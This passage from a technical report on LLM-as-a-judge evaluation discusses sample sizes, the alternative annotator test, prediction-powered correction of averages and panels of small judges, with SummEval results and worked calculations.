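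Two local judges passed stage 3 on six of the seven measures, but they have 27 and 31 billion parameters, making them larger than the small judges in this report. The rule for passing is also lenient. A local judge passes on a measure if the confidence interval for its difference from the standard includes zero, so a small or noisy test makes passing easier by widening the interval. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that passing is not evidence of equivalence, and that judges can agree because they share a bias. They have not yet carried out stage 6, so the study shows that screening can catch faulty scores but not that the remaining judges are accurate.

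### How much a sample can show

Suppose a judge's coherence scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with human ratings on 100 randomly chosen texts. To find the margin of error, convert the correlation to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.5 / 0.5) = 0.549

margin = 1.96 / √(n − 3) = 1.96 / √97 = 0.199

The 95% interval for z runs from 0.350 to 0.748. Converting the endpoints back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) gives correlations of 0.34 and 0.63, so the judge could be poor or fairly good. With 300 texts, the interval for the correlation would be 0.41 to 0.58.

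A second judge with a correlation of 0.6 on the same 100 texts would look better, but the lead could easily be luck. If the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, a developer needs about 310 texts, scored by both judges, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Testing the judges on different texts would take about 760 texts per judge. A simple check is to draw new samples from the rated texts, with replacement, and count how often the second judge still comes out ahead.

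Some criteria need more texts than others. In SummEval, only about 10% of the experts' fluency ratings are 3 or lower, so a random sample of 100 summaries contains roughly ten with clear faults. The Pearson correlation depends heavily on them. A developer can include more texts that the judge scored low, as long as every text has a known chance of selection and the analysis gives less weight to the overrepresented ones.

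A developer who can collect 300 ratings per criterion must also choose between one rating for each of 300 texts and three for each of 100. Using more texts gives a more precise average, but collecting several ratings per text shows how closely people agree. Without knowing that, it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.5 is good. If the developer uses the ratings to choose among several prompts, a fair test of the winning prompt requires new ratings, because the best of ten prompts on 100 texts is probably ahead partly by chance.

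### Can the judge replace an annotator?

A correlation doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough to use in place of a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people rate the same random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100.
2. Leave out one person. For each text, measure how far that person's score is from the other people's scores, and how far the judge's score is from them.
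3. Count the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge's lower cost, and the suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
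5. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For scores on a scale, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose three people give the bridge summary 3, 4 and 5 for coherence, and the judge gives it 4. Leaving out the person who gave it 5, the distances from the other two scores are:

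Person: √((2² + 1²) / 2) = 1.58

Judge: √((1² + 0²) / 2) = 0.71

The judge wins on this text, but it can pass without winning on most texts. With a margin of 0.2 and a large enough sample, a judge can pass while trailing a person by almost 20 percentage points. A pass therefore means that the judge is an acceptable substitute given its price.

The test assumes that the sample represents the texts the judge will score, and that the annotators are competent. If the annotators are careless, a poor judge can beat them, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well they agree with one another. The annotators should also work independently. The SummEval experts had seen one another's scores, which probably made each of them harder for a judge to beat.

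When tested on all 1,600 SummEval summaries with the margin for experts, six prompted judges won against the following shares of the three experts. A judge passes if its share is at least 0.5.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small version | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
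| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The small Llama model passed for coherence and relevance, although its Pearson correlations with the experts were only 0.36 and 0.38. No judge passed for fluency, mainly because the judges were too strict. The experts gave a fluency score of 5 to 88% of summaries, while Llama gave it to 9% and GPT-4o to 3%. Adding four rated examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share to 58%, so a judge's strictness can be fairly easy to change.

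Mistral passed on consistency even though it would be useless for finding inconsistent summaries. It gave 97% of summaries a 5, close to the experts' 89%, but its scores had a correlation of just 0.10 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare scores when most scores are the same. A developer should also check the correlation.

The test requires the same people to rate many of the same texts, which crowd workers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the original alpha.

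In Omar and colleagues' SummEval test, the human alpha was 0.60, and a judge could lower it by at most 0.04 and still pass. Replacing one rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.65. With six open judges of 3 to 14 billion parameters, alpha fell to between 0.28 and 0.51, so none of them passed with the standard prompt. Llama 3.1 8B did worst. This test and the earlier one used different prompts, and Omar and colleagues report a single figure rather than one for each criterion. But the earlier test also has a generous margin for experts, and it measures how often the judge is closer, not how large its errors are. The small Llama model's passes on that test are therefore weak evidence that it can replace an expert.

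Across all of Omar and colleagues' datasets, and with the best prompt for each judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of 20, Gemma 3 12B on 8 of 17 and Llama 3.1 8B on 2 of 12. On one set of images with known labels, 9 combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. In simulations, a judge that was truly better than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1.

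### Correcting an average

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful for estimating an average. Suppose it scores 1,000 summaries from one system and gives them a mean of 4.2. People rate 100 of them, chosen at random. On those 100, the judge's mean is 4.3 and the people's is 3.9, so the judge is too generous by about 0.4 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this error from the judge's overall mean:

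corrected mean = 4.2 − (4.3 − 3.9) = 3.8

(Strictly, the first figure should be the judge's mean on the 900 unrated summaries, 4.19, but the result still rounds to 3.8.) The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate or its errors to follow any pattern, but the summaries that people rate must be chosen at random. If people rated only the summaries that were hard for the judge to rate, its error on those might be very different from its error on the rest.

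The corrected mean has a margin of error. If the differences between the judge's and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin is about 0.2 points either way with 100 human-rated summaries. Scoring more summaries with the judge hardly reduces it.

For a judge that agrees poorly with people, the full correction can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge's scores are as spread out as the human ones, this happens whenever the correlation is below 0.5, because the estimated error is then noisier than the human mean itself. A weight, λ, solves the problem. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the weighted version as

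estimate = people's mean + λ × (judge's mean on unrated texts − judge's mean on rated texts)

With λ at 1, this is the full correction. With λ at 0, it is the human mean of 3.9. In between, at 0.5, the estimate would be about 3.85. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones:

λ = covariance of judge and human scores / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge scores)

Here n is the number of rated texts and N the number of unrated ones. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r² / (1 + n/N)) times the variance from human ratings alone, where r is the Pearson correlation. When N is much larger than n, this factor approaches 1 − r². The next table shows how many human ratings the combination is worth when people have rated 100 texts.

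| Correlation with people | 900 unrated texts | Unlimited unrated texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 369 | 526 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at most about a quarter of the human ratings, and one with 0.7 saves at most about half. The saving differs by criterion. On SummEval, Phi-4's rank correlations were 0.62 for coherence and 0.42 for fluency. If its Pearson correlations are similar, 100 human ratings plus the judge would be worth at most about 160 human ratings for coherence and 120 for fluency.

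For yes-or-no verdicts, an older method uses the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge passes 70% of summaries, and the human sample shows that it passes 90% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones. The true share of good summaries is then

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.60

Dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method. For yes-or-no verdicts, its weighted version is also as precise as any method of this kind can be. For scores from 1 to 5, precision may improve if each judge score is first replaced with the average human score of the texts that received it. For example, if texts that the judge scored 5 have a human average of 4.3, each 5 becomes 4.3.

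Unlike a corrected mean, that replacement can also help a developer discard texts below a certain human score. But it can't separate two texts that the judge scored the same. With 100 ratings, some of the five averages may also be based on only a few texts.

To compare two systems, a developer needs a human sample from each, since the judge may overrate one more than the other. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings based on human choices between answers. The method can select which models people compare as results come in, and it weights each human choice according to how likely those models were to be selected. If the judge's predictions don't help with a comparison, the method gives them a weight of about zero.

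### Why a better correction won't save much more

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when scores are yes or no and people rate a random sample, no unbiased method can save more human ratings than the weighted correction. They also show that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ratings is at most 0.5. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed for the same precision, however many texts it scores.

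For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. A judge that marks every answer correct reaches that accuracy with a correlation of zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed. At the other extreme, the judge might reject all the wrong answers and some correct ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each human rating is as informative as 1.8 ratings without the judge.

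Ranking models without any human ratings is even riskier. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of every model's answers, its score for each model can be off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, so only a gap of more than 20 points between two models guarantees the right order.

In tests on multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently increased the gain, which is another reason to prefer a judge that provides them.

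The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Spotting an incoherent summary may well be easier than writing a good one. But to double the value of human ratings, a judge's scores must correlate with them at about 0.71, and none of the small prompted judges that Laddha and colleagues tested on SummEval reached that on any criterion.

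### SLMEval and human preferences between models

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, use human choices to adjust how a small judge ranks several models. The judge is a compressed Llama 3.1 that scores two models' answers from 1 to 10. The method gives each evaluated model a weight p, and model i beats model j if

pᵢ × score of i > pⱼ × score of j

The weights add up to 1 and must fit the human choices. If people prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, X must have at least 60% of the two models' combined weight. Many sets of weights may meet such conditions, so the method uses the most even set, meaning the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With only these two models, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the judge scores an answer from X at 6 and one from Y at 8, the weighted scores are 3.6 and 3.2, so X wins.

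Daynauth and colleagues tested this on two features of a to-do list app, with 360 human comparisons for each. The Spearman correlation with human judgements was 0.57 for recommendations and 0.48 for daily pep talks, compared with −0.55 and 0.41 for G-Eval without probability averaging.

These correlations compare rankings of models, so the number of models matters more than the number of texts. With ten models, for example, a Spearman correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The weights also bring much of the human ranking into the result. The main text does not mention separate human comparisons for testing, and if the same comparisons were used to set the weights and test the method, the correlations are too high. A new model has no weight until people have compared it with others, so the method is less useful for a developer who changes a model every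 week.

The paper reports that, on a public set of answer pairs, the small judge cost a fifth as much as a simple GPT-4 scorer, a tenth as much as G-Eval and a thirtieth as much as the most accurate GPT-4 method. The small judge's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 52.7% for the simple scorer, 45% for G-Eval and 62.5% for the most accurate method. These costs cover only running the judges, and paying people for several hundred comparisons could easily outweigh the saving in a small project.

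### Passing on the difficult cases

A small judge can also share the work with a larger one. In CascadedEval, the method that Huang and colleagues propose after their tests of trained judges, the small judge evaluates every case and GPT-4 re-evaluates those on which the small judge has low confidence. They report that this matches GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. The cost per text is

cost = small judge + share passed on × large judge

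Running M-Prometheus 14B on 100,000 texts and passing half of them on to GPT-4o would cost about 470 dollars, at the earlier prices of 32 and 875 dollars per 100,000 evaluations. The total depends almost entirely on how many texts the small judge passes on, because running it costs so little.

Passing uncertain cases to GPT-4 works only if the small judge has low confidence when it is wrong. The older trained judges chose the better-written wrong answer in most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and a judge that makes such mistakes with high confidence would never pass them on. A developer can check for this by having people rate a random sample of the high-confidence cases for each criterion. People can also rate the uncertain cases instead of GPT-4. This improves the individual scores, but the uncertain cases are not a random sample, so their ratings can't be used for the simple correction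 to the judge's average.

### Panels of small judges

Averaging the scores of several small judges cancels out some of their errors, but not the errors they share. If each of k judges has a correlation of r with people and c with each other judge, and their scores are equally spread out, the correlation of their average with people is

R = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

The table shows the result when each judge has a correlation of 0.5 with people.

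| Correlation between judges | One judge | Three judges | Ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (unrelated errors) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The three models that Huang and colleagues trained on the same data correlated with one another at 0.95 or above on one test, so a panel of them would add almost nothing. The two small judges in Tiwari's study came from different families and correlated at 0.53. By the same reasoning, their average would correlate with human ratings at about 0.35, barely above the 0.34 of the Qwen model alone.

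Evidence on panels of judges is mixed. DeShong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a panel of small judges from different families could follow human ratings better than one large judge. In the SummEval tests by Calderon and colleagues, a panel that combined GPT and Gemini models with several prompts reached a Pearson correlation of 0.58, while GPT-4o-mini alone, with four rated examples in its prompt, reached 0.60. A developer who has human ratings can subtract them from each judge's scores to find its errors, calculate how those errors correlate between judges, and add a judge to the panel only if its errors differ from those of the others.
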